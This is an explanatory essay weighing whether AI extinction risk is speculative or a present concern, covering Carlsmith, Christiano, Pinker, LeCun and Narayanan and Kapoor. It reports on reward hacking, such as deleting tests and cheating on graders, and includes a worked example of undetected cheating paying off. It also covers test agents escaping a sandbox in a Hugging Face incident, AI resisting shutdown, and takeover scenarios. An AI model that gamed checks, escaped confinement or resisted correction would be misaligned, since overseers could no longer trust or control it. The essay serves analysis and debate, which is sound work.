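# AI agency and extinction risk: speculative danger or present concern?

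## What the question asks

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems, or people who use them, cause the death of every human. The worry dates back to at least 1951, when the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

The question became front-page news in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. On 10 September the cognitive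 scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that today's machines are neither superintelligent nor trying to take over the world.

Coxon would not dispute that. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction," according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*. He thinks the worst that current models can do is hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. Hubinger also rates the risk from current models as low, according to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'*. Both men fear a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. So the two camps agree about the AI systems of 2026 more than the headlines suggested. They disagree about what the disaster would consist of, what an AI would have to be before it could cause one,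 and what makes a danger "present" or "speculative".

### Four different disasters

Insiders use the nickname p(doom) for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster, but they disagree about which outcomes count. As Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Axios listed Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction beside an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of the chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different event. Samuel Marks, who does safety research at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" without specifying which other outcomes he counts.

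Extinction is the death of every human being. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the news agency AFP the example of a future AI that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere, which would leave people no refuge. Prothom Alo carried the interview in *Doomsday tech*.

A mass-casualty disaster kills many people but leaves survivors. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50 to 100 million people, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes it with the Black Death as a catastrophe that allows for eventual recovery. Even a death rate close to 100% can fall far short of extinction. A disease that killed 99% of the people now alive would leave about 80 million survivors.

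Existential catastrophe is the wider term, covering both extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove, one of the examples in Grey and Segerie, would qualify even if billions of people were still alive.

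An AI takeover is a state in which AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens and people can no longer stop them. This could happen without a single death. The systems could run the power stations, the banks and the armies, defeat every attempt to switch them off, and otherwise leave people to get on with their lives. Carlsmith argues for the permanent disempowerment of humanity in one premise and for its being an existential catastrophe in another, but his argument doesn't require everyone to die. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, also stops short of predicting human extinction. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and Axios quotes him as saying that "most people could die" if that happens.

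These distinctions determine what a piece of evidence shows. Proof that AI could seize control would not show that everyone would die. A takeover would also be no less likely if someone proved that no pathogen could reach every inhabited island.

Each outcome also has more than one possible cause. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system, as when a terrorist has a model help design a virus. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intended, as when a programmer asks a model to make software pass its tests and the model deletes the tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an evidence review guided by more than 100 independent experts, defines misalignment more broadly, as goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly" (quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals).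 A model that faithfully helps the terrorist is misaligned under the broader definition, because society did not want it to help, but under the narrower one the case is misuse, because the model is doing what its user intended.

Grey and Segerie add systemic risks, in which harm comes from the way many AI systems and institutions interact, even if no single system behaves badly. They also warn that most real cases will have more than one cause. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, so a misaligned system that its owners can still switch off does not qualify.

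### What counts as an agent

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that works through a task with little human input. Suppose a traveller asks one to get her to New York before noon on Thursday for under 400 dollars. The agent searches an airline's site, finds that the cheapest flight lands at 2 p.m., and picks an earlier one. The payment page rejects the booking because the passport field is empty, so the agent looks up her passport number in a folder she has let it read, fills in the field and tries again. It then opens the confirmation email and checks the date.

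This is agency in the functional sense, which means choosing and adjusting actions over many steps to bring about an outcome, whether or not the system experiences anything. Carlsmith uses almost the same example to explain agency in people: someone buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack.

Agency in the strong sense means having goals that no designer or user supplied, and some people add that the agent must be alive or conscious. The booking agent lacks this, because its goal came from the traveller and it has nothing further to pursue once she has her ticket. Carlsmith allows that a system can plan as an agent when somebody gives it a task, yet have no continuing objectives between tasks.

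Misalignment complicates this picture. Marks points out that developers cannot program an AI's behaviour the way they program ordinary software; they use training methods that nudge it. Suppose training left a model with a persistent tendency to keep itself running, which no designer or user had asked for. That goal would in one respect be the model's own, but it would not show that the model was alive or conscious. Coxon made a similar point when he told the New York City Council on 5 October that developers do not know how to keep models from setting their own goals, as Boursorama reported in *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Someone who replies that AI has no goals of its own may mean that it has no inner life or that it could not acquire an aim nobody intended. Only the second claim bears on the danger, since a system that resisted being shut down would do the same damage whether or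 not it felt anything.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

The booking agent has functional agency and threatens nobody, so a dangerous system must have something more. Carlsmith proposes three properties.

Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. Many smaller systems working together can meet this condition, and superintelligence is not required. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power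 or tried to stop humans from turning it off, and whether it uses that knowledge when it plans.

A real system can have some of these properties and lack others. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves, but it models only the game. A text model that writes an excellent business plan on request is planning, in Carlsmith's sense, only if it selected the words to advance some objective. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses strategic awareness alongside a related property, situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. A model could have situational awareness without knowing what more computing power would do for it.

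Carlsmith insists on planning and awareness because a system that has them differs from an ordinary accident. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. An AI system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to contain such a system before it harmed everyone, and easier to imagine them failing against an adversary that plans around them. He presents this as one of several routes to catastrophe, and anyone who thinks catastrophe needs no agent will dispute his claim about containment.

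The three properties don't make a system dangerous by themselves. Carlsmith deliberately defined them broadly enough to include some systems that might threaten nobody. His argument for catastrophe needs further premises: that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to deploy, and that some deployed systems will seek power on a scale that grows until people permanently lose theirs. In 2021 he judged that existing AI lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both.

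### "Present" and "speculative"

Calling extinction risk a present concern can mean that the dangerous system already exists. Almost nobody in the September dispute claimed this. Coxon denied it, and Russell told AFP that existential fears do not concern current systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in Veiga's summary, finds that current systems have early forms of some of the relevant abilities, but that these are as yet too weak for people to lose control of the systems. The events on record are smaller in scale. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that these had "generally been security incidents".

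Coxon and Marks give up the claim about today's systems but still hold that the harm could come within a few years. Marcus rejects that timeline. He presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually, but he does not expect machines to try to take over any time soon. He adds that a motive and a superior intellect together would not explain how every person dies.

The phrase can also mean that action is due now, whenever the harm would come. Russell thinks misuse by humans is the higher risk for the next year or two, and he urges governments to license AI as they license aviation and medicine. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the situation is "still controllable" but that governments should still act. Someone could also expect the danger within five years and yet oppose every measure on offer today, believing that none would work or that they would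 do more harm than good.

The word "speculative" is just as loose. It may mean unproven, and extinction by AI is certainly unproven, since it has not happened and no experiment short of the event could show that it will. Grey and Segerie stress that humanity could not learn from such a mistake, because nobody would be able to try again. That is a fair reason not to demand proof in advance. But false alarms are also hard to rule out, because no one can test a warning about a machine that nobody has built.

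"Speculative" may instead mean improbable. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, says he has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). The word may also mean that nobody can estimate the chance. Abbass called the percentages in circulation "absolutely unscientific", and Veiga found no widely accepted estimate and no consensus.

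People switch between these meanings, but it is a mistake to go from "nobody can know the odds" to "the odds are low", because anyone who thinks the chance can't be estimated has no basis for calling it small. LeCun comes close to making this mistake. Axios reports him as saying that any guess is a wild one and also that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". One can rank two dangers without having a number for either, but a ranking is still an estimate. Carlsmith has some sympathy with people who distrust all forecasts decades ahead. He answers that the difficulty of forecasting advanced AI doesn't justify assuming that its probability is very low, and that people's actions amount to bets about the future even when they make no forecast.

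### A dam that is not yet full

Suppose the reservoir behind a dam above a town is half full, and an inspector finds a crack in the dam wall ten metres above the waterline. A resident who says the crack endangers nobody today is right, because no water touches it.

The spring snowmelt will bring the water up to the crack in eight months, and the repair takes six months once the council votes for it. Those six months are the lead time, the time needed to put a safeguard in place after deciding to do so. The council can therefore wait two months without adding risk, but it must vote by then, even though the danger is entirely in the future. Each week of delay after that means another week of water standing against an unrepaired wall.

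If the repair took only two weeks, the council could reasonably wait for the winter's snowfall figures, and it could wait even longer if engineers could keep the water level low whenever they liked. The inspector doesn't need to know the exact probability that the wall will fail, but the council would want a rough estimate before spending the town's whole budget on the repair.

Whether AI is such a case is a separate question. The council knows that the crack exists, how fast the water is rising and how long the repair will take, and engineers have studied other dams that failed. Nobody has comparable knowledge about an AI system that could kill everyone. Some sceptics raise an objection that comes before any question of timing. Speaking in Paris on 16 September, LeCun said that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, are very limited and offer no viable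 path to human-like intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026). If he is right, even rapid progress in these models does not bring extinction closer.

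## The view that extinction would need an agent that does not exist

LeCun's doubt about language models is one of several reasons sceptics give for setting extinction aside. These reasons all start from the idea that, to kill everyone, a machine would have to pursue some end with enough persistence and power to defeat everyone trying to stop it, and that no such machine exists. The sceptics disagree about what is missing. Some think an algorithm can never have goals of its own. Others think a machine might one day have them, but that today's methods will not get there. Others expect machines to hold only the power that people choose to give them. Still others argue that even a superintelligence with goals could act only through computers.

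Nobody needs to prepare for a dangerous agent that can never exist. But if one is twenty years away, preparations need to start early enough to be finished by then.

### An algorithm has no goals of its own

The most radical objection comes from biology. Johannes Jaeger, in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), compares living things with algorithms and finds three differences:

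1. An organism makes itself. A cell's enzymes build its membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that they can work. Because an organism can maintain itself in this way, it can set its own goals. An algorithm gets its goal from outside.
2. An organism has no separate software and hardware. Computers keep the two as far apart as possible, which is why the same program can run on many different machines.
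3. An organism lives in a "large world", where most problems are ill-defined and it has to work out what matters. An algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the problem.

Jaeger concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the all-round ability of a human mind, is not possible within the current framework of AI research, however large the models become. He calls the architecture "too flat" because it lacks the circular organisation of a living thing, in which the parts produce the whole and the whole maintains the parts. He would drop the term "AI agent" and rename the field "algorithmic mimicry". A conclusion about extinction requires the added premise that nothing without goals of its own could wipe out humanity.

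That premise is hard to defend. The smallpox virus had no goals and could not reproduce without a host's cells, yet it killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. People eradicated it, partly because a virus cannot foresee a vaccination campaign and plan around it. But foresight doesn't require goals of one's own in Jaeger's sense. The chess program Stockfish looks many moves ahead and beats the best human players, though its goal came from its programmers.

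In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill us all. They use the chess engine Stockfish to set aside the question of whether machines really want anything. Whether Stockfish "wants" to win, they write, is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* rejects this. It accuses people like Yudkowsky of retreating from predicting that machines will develop malign intentions to insisting that it doesn't matter whether they have any. It maintains that consciousness and wanting make a difference to what we should expect a machine to do.

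This complaint has some merit. Stockfish defends its king with great skill, but it has never tried to stop anyone from switching off the computer between games, so an observer who took its "wanting" literally would predict the wrong thing. This is because Stockfish models only a chessboard. A system with what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness would also represent the off switch. Whether it then did anything about the switch would depend on the tendencies it had picked up in training. Neither representing the switch nor acting on it obviously requires consciousness or life.

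Jaeger's claim that algorithms can cope only with problems somebody has defined for them is a stronger reason to doubt disaster, because it concerns competence. If he is right, they would be hopeless at overpowering people, who change the rules as they go. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 challenge this claim. Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* describes how they were supposed to solve problems inside a closed test environment, but got out, coordinated with one another and searched the internet for solutions and hints on how to do well in the test. Nobody had defined escape as part of the problem. Jaeger could answer that a test score is as well-defined a goal as any, and that computer networks are also orderly and rule-bound. He would be right about the goal, since people supplied it.

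Even if Jaeger is right, he rules out agency only in the strong sense, and only for machines built as they are today. A system with good foresight could still cause extinction while pursuing a goal it was given.

### Intelligence is not a wish to rule

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, focuses more on what an intelligent machine would want than on what machines can be. On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate on AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and explained his doubts in writing. He still describes most doom scenarios as preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser. In this thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI to make paperclips, and it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including human bodies.

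Part of Pinker's case is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that handles some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. A related idea is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* is an email exchange with Pinker that grew out of an article on that subject.

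This is a good argument against an omniscient machine, since even the most brilliant chemist still has to run the reaction. But a machine could be dangerous without being omniscient. Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. Alexander replies that his own argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3.

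Pinker also thinks the extinction scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he traced the confusion to human evolution, which produced reasoning and rivalry together, although reasoning does not require rivalry. He has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, objected that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying switched on or having money and computing power, help with almost any goal. An AI that pursued only paperclips would have a reason to acquire money and computing power, and to resist anyone who interfered, even if it had no desire to dominate.

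The objection is sound, but it applies most clearly to systems with open-ended goals. The agent that booked the flight to New York has no use for more computing power once it has the ticket. A Chinese summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, points out that the paperclip story presupposes an AI that fanatically pursues a single goal. Pinker and his critics therefore need to settle whether training will produce systems with open-ended goals, a question that a joke about alpha males does not help answer.

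According to the same summary, Pinker takes seriously the risks from bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and he calls for careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control. He also admits that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. This admission weakens his case, because if machines get their goals from the people who build them, the safety of those goals depends on how careful the builders are. His argument gives a reason to think extinction is unlikely if engineers do their work well, but it does not show that extinction is impossible.

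### Today's methods lead somewhere else

LeCun's doubt about language models counts against extinction only if a machine would need something like human intelligence to overpower humanity. Even if it would, another kind of AI might reach that level. LeCun runs a company that is pursuing a different kind of AI, and if it or a competitor succeeds, his argument about language models is no reason to think the result is safe. Marcus also expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. On this view the danger comes later, and how much later depends on research that nobody has done yet. Overpowering humanity may not require human-like intelligence anyway, since a system could lack much of what a human mind can do and still be better than any human at breaking into computers or designing molecules.

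Forecasts about the limits of language models have a poor record. By 2022 Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and reports that Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem. In 2023 Pinker remarked that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander collected these examples to win an argument, so they are not a fair sample of sceptics' predictions. But Pinker has conceded the main point, that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

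It was wrong here to infer a permanent limit on a method from a mistake that a model makes today. LeCun's claim is broader than a puzzle about trophies, so solving the puzzle does not refute it. Alexander grants that progress will level off at some point, and says only that nobody has given a compelling reason to think it will do so just short of human ability.

Sceptics reasonably question whether benchmark scores are good evidence of progress. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that this says very little about whether it can practise law. The exam rewards retrieving and applying memorised information, which is what language models do best. The essay compares a solved benchmark to a false summit, from which the climber sees another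 peak. But a sceptic who dismisses every solved benchmark this way can never be proved wrong. A prediction that language models will hit a limit is much more useful if it includes a task they will fail at and a date.

People who think AI is already very capable can also be sceptical about extinction. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet he told Mounk that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" popularised by science fiction, and ranked it with the chance that aliens land tomorrow. His view avoids LeCun's problem, because more capable models would not undermine it. But he needs some other reason to believe that very capable machines will stay harmless.

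### Machines hold the power that people give them

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think the thing to watch is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but are vastly more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, like electricity.

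Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared route to disaster as two steps. Capable systems acquire more and more power, and powerful systems then escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think that nobody can block the first step, so they try to make sure that powerful systems will have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first step instead. They argue that control remains a human choice, because an AI system can do catastrophic harm only if it has great power, and people and institutions decide how much power it gets and have good means and reasons to limit it.

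Most ways to control an AI system are familiar from other kinds of engineering. If a hospital uses an AI system to order drugs, auditors can test it before it goes into service. The hospital can give it access to the ordering system and nothing else, following the principle of "least privilege". A circuit breaker can halt any order above a set size, and a pharmacist can cancel an order before the drugs leave the warehouse. A simpler and more reliable program can monitor the AI system and alert a person when something looks odd. None of these measures requires anyone to know whether the system has goals or to approve everything it does.

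Part of the evidence that people will be careful with AI is how slowly they have adopted it where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This is a reason for caution in adopting complex models, as they argue, but the hospitals discovered the problem by using the tool on patients.

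Competition is the main difficulty for this view. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if a person has to approve every action, either the person becomes a rubber stamp or the arrangement is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They also expect a constant temptation to let AI systems carry out larger tasks from start to finish with less human oversight. They answer that badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can deal with the remaining risks. Self-driving cars are their best example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry in safety. Cruise moved faster, had its licence revoked and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

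Cars may be an unusually favourable example. A crash is public and immediate, and the company that built the car gets the blame. An agent with more access than it should have could save its owner money for years before anything went wrong, and the harm might then fall on strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulators made them bear the cost. They acknowledge that social media has gone differently from cars and aviation. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because the capabilities are classified and the dynamics unusual. This is a large omission, because armies have weapons, and an army that lets machines decide faster than enemy officers can think gains an advantage that no consumer market offers.

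If control is a human choice, it also matters which humans choose. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames the "eccentric way this small group of companies" is pursuing AI, and thinks AI innovation could safely continue if those companies changed course. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view but less reassuring, because it makes safety depend on a few competing firms.

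A second difficulty is that a system may take power that nobody gave it. In July, the agents in the Hugging Face incident got internet access that people had decided they should not have. A rule of least privilege depends on the software that enforces it, and a system that is good at hacking can find that software's weak points. The incident was a long way from permanent loss of control, since people still owned the computers on which the agents ran. But it does count against the premise that people decide how much power an AI system gets.

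Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander writes that successive models have become better at political forecasting, but this does not show that they beat trained teams. Narayanan and Kapoor demand strong evidence on persuasion. They dismiss an experiment in which a model talked people into giving up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity of their own accord. If either prediction clearly failed, their case for control would be weaker, since it rests on AI systems being no more capable than people who have AI to help them.

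Their conclusion is more modest than many who cite them assume. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, and say they do not know what will come after the world they describe. They claim that people can prevent loss of control by ordinary means for as long as they keep choosing to, but they do not claim that it is impossible or predict when it might happen. They also claim that drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

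### A superintelligence would still be confined to computers

The argument from confinement is that even a superintelligence with goals of its own and no scruples would still be software, so it could act only within digital systems. It could wreck the networks that banking, communications and much else depend on. People would lose a way of life, but they would survive, or at least some of them would. This argument does not depend on what goes on inside the machine or on how sensibly people behave.

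The argument depends on people being able to survive without those networks, which has some historical support because everyone did so until the middle of the twentieth century. It depends even more on software having limited physical reach. Software must be unable to kill on a vast scale by operating equipment that computers already control, such as power grids and water plants, or by paying, deceiving or threatening people into doing the physical work. Both conditions must still hold as factories, laboratories and vehicles become more automated.

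People who expect AI to cause extinction do not generally imagine software doing it alone. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a sequel to his letter, opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. In it, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved" and presides over cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. For about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker does not find this credible, but by the time the AI kills anyone, it has industry, pathogens and robots. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be confined to computers could agree with *AI 2027* that software needs some way to act on the physical world, but disagree about whether it would ever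 get one.

If the confinement were permanent, this argument, unlike the others, would rule out extinction caused by an AI acting alone, however intelligent the AI became and whatever it was trying to do. If the confinement is only true of the machines of 2026, it only delays the danger, and the delay gets shorter with every laboratory and factory that people connect to AI systems. In either case, it does not protect against misuse, because a terrorist can carry out a model's instructions himself.

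## The view that extinction risk is already a present concern

Sceptics can deny that any dangerous AI agent exists today and still expect one eventually. People who call extinction a present concern reply in two ways. Some think such an agent is arriving now and is at most a few years away. Others accept that the danger lies in the future, at an unknown date, but say governments must act today anyway. These claims are easy to confuse because both lead to calls for urgent action, but they need different evidence. If AI progress stalled next year, the first claim would be wrong, while the second would be largely unaffected.

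Paul Christiano has made the fullest case that the agent is arriving. In his Hinton Lectures, delivered in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". After a takeover, he said, Donald Trump could do no more to stop the systems than a lone citizen could to stop the US military. He thought there was a material risk even in the next six to 12 months.

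Christiano used to be less alarmed. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a long-standing believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he told Patel that his most obvious mistake had been to underestimate how fast things would move.

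### From high scores to a takeover

Christiano's argument has five premises:

1. Training rewards AI models for high scores, so it produces models that pursue high scores, if necessary by cheating and hiding it.
2. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and developers have no other remedy that they can yet rely on.
3. AI systems are starting to automate AI research, so their abilities will probably grow much faster over the next year or two.
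4. Far more capable models with the same fault would have reason to treat people as obstacles and to put themselves beyond human control.
5. Such models would be strong enough to succeed.

He concludes that the risk of a takeover is high even if governments respond realistically, and that it would be roughly 50 percent if developers built AI the fastest and easiest way.

The concern begins with how models are trained. Suppose a developer wants a model to write software that passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, an automatic grader scores each one, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can pass by writing a working program, or by finding the file of expected answers and copying them. Training strengthens both behaviours equally because it depends only on the score.

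Developers can punish a model for cheating only when they catch it. Suppose that a pass earns one point, a failure earns nothing, and honest work passes 60 percent of the time, for an average of 0.6 points. Cheating earns one point if the grader misses it and loses one point if the grader detects it. A crude trick that the grader detects 30 percent of the time earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so training discourages it. A subtle trick that the grader detects only 5 percent of the time earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points, so training encourages it. With these invented numbers, any trick that the grader detects less than 20 percent of the time earns more on average than honest work.

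Developers can raise the penalty or improve the grader, but neither helps against a trick that nobody notices. Training doesn't always produce subtle cheating, though, because a model has to stumble on a subtle trick before training can reinforce it. Rob Wiblin says in his introduction to the lectures that models only "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop".

Developers have other methods. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. He now calls it "extremely difficult to scale" and expects it to break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. One likely reason is that people can't usefully rate work they no longer understand. Developers can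 also have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, or read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Christiano says nobody has yet shown that these methods work, as Antena 3 reported in *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. This lack of proof is a good reason not to rely on them, but it isn't evidence that they will fail.

### Why Christiano expects it so soon

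Misbehaving models could remain a manageable nuisance for decades if their abilities grew slowly. But Christiano's three-year timeline depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each improvement speeds up the next. In his second lecture, he cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems completed fewer than 2 percent of them acceptably, and he said the figure was now around 40 percent, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

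Christiano also argued that AI-driven advances in mathematics in October surpassed the previous decade's progress, and asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, so a model can try thousands of approaches and find out which ones work, while a new idea for training models may take weeks on thousands of chips to test. He conceded that machine learning is "messier" and more limited by computing power, as BetaKit reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). But he replied that it also attracts much more attention and investment.

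There is more direct evidence, but outsiders cannot inspect it. Christiano told Patel that the available data are consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in pace over the past six to 12 months, despite diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. He called the public benchmark data "very noisy". Three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and reached a similar conclusion, but they could not publish the results. Infobae noted that Christiano complained about this. Two months earlier, he put the odds of sustained acceleration at one in two. He now puts them at about two in three, but has low confidence in the data behind the change.

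Alexander's reply to Pinker gives some support to the general direction, though not to the speed. He lists failed predictions that models would stop improving, and he disputes Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on any given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. Models that translate well also tend to write better sonnets and forecast political events better, often without special training in those skills.

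Alexander has a fairly good answer to Pinker's point about measurement. He compares it to a 2017 joke paper, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has several dimensions. A cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, even though it is hard to rank a tall thin man against a short fat one. Alexander accepts that current models are better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects them to surpass people even at the models' weakest skills if every skill keeps improving.

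Predictions about that kind of "if" have been wrong before. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander remembers critics who said AI would get far only if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then found the money by ordinary means. So it is risky to assume that a step is impossible because nobody has yet taken it. But the critics' mistake about where progress would stop does not show that progress is about to accelerate.

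Christiano told his Toronto audience there was "really no evidence that that slowdown will occur in the next four years". Even if he is right, his timetable of a high risk within three years requires progress to accelerate, not just continue steadily. The best evidence of acceleration is the data at Anthropic that METR could not publish.

### Better at what, and for what purpose?

A graph of test scores can show roughly what models will be able to do, but not what they will use those abilities for. The skills that Alexander says have improved together include agency, situational awareness and working on long tasks. These skills would help a system that was trying to take over, but would not give it a reason to try.

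Christiano's main example is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents, which he thinks followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would. But according to Wiblin's summary, the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Both traits would have to appear in later systems for Christiano's prediction to come true.

He thinks they could grow out of the pursuit of high scores. He asked his audience what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. A model that has cheated for a score has a reason to prefer that nobody finds out and corrects it. It would do better if someone had hacked the information people rely on, or if people were distracted or fewer of them were paying attention. A capable enough system could act on that preference. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte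 que un accidente de IA* (2026) describes the sequence he has in mind: an AI, still acting on the same motive, takes control of one company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, until it has displaced humanity.

Mowshowitz shares much of Christiano's alarm, but he suspects many people won't believe such an incident could snowball, and he lists several ways it might end better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in the computers it had seized. It might decide the attempt was too risky. People might notice the problem while they could still reverse it.

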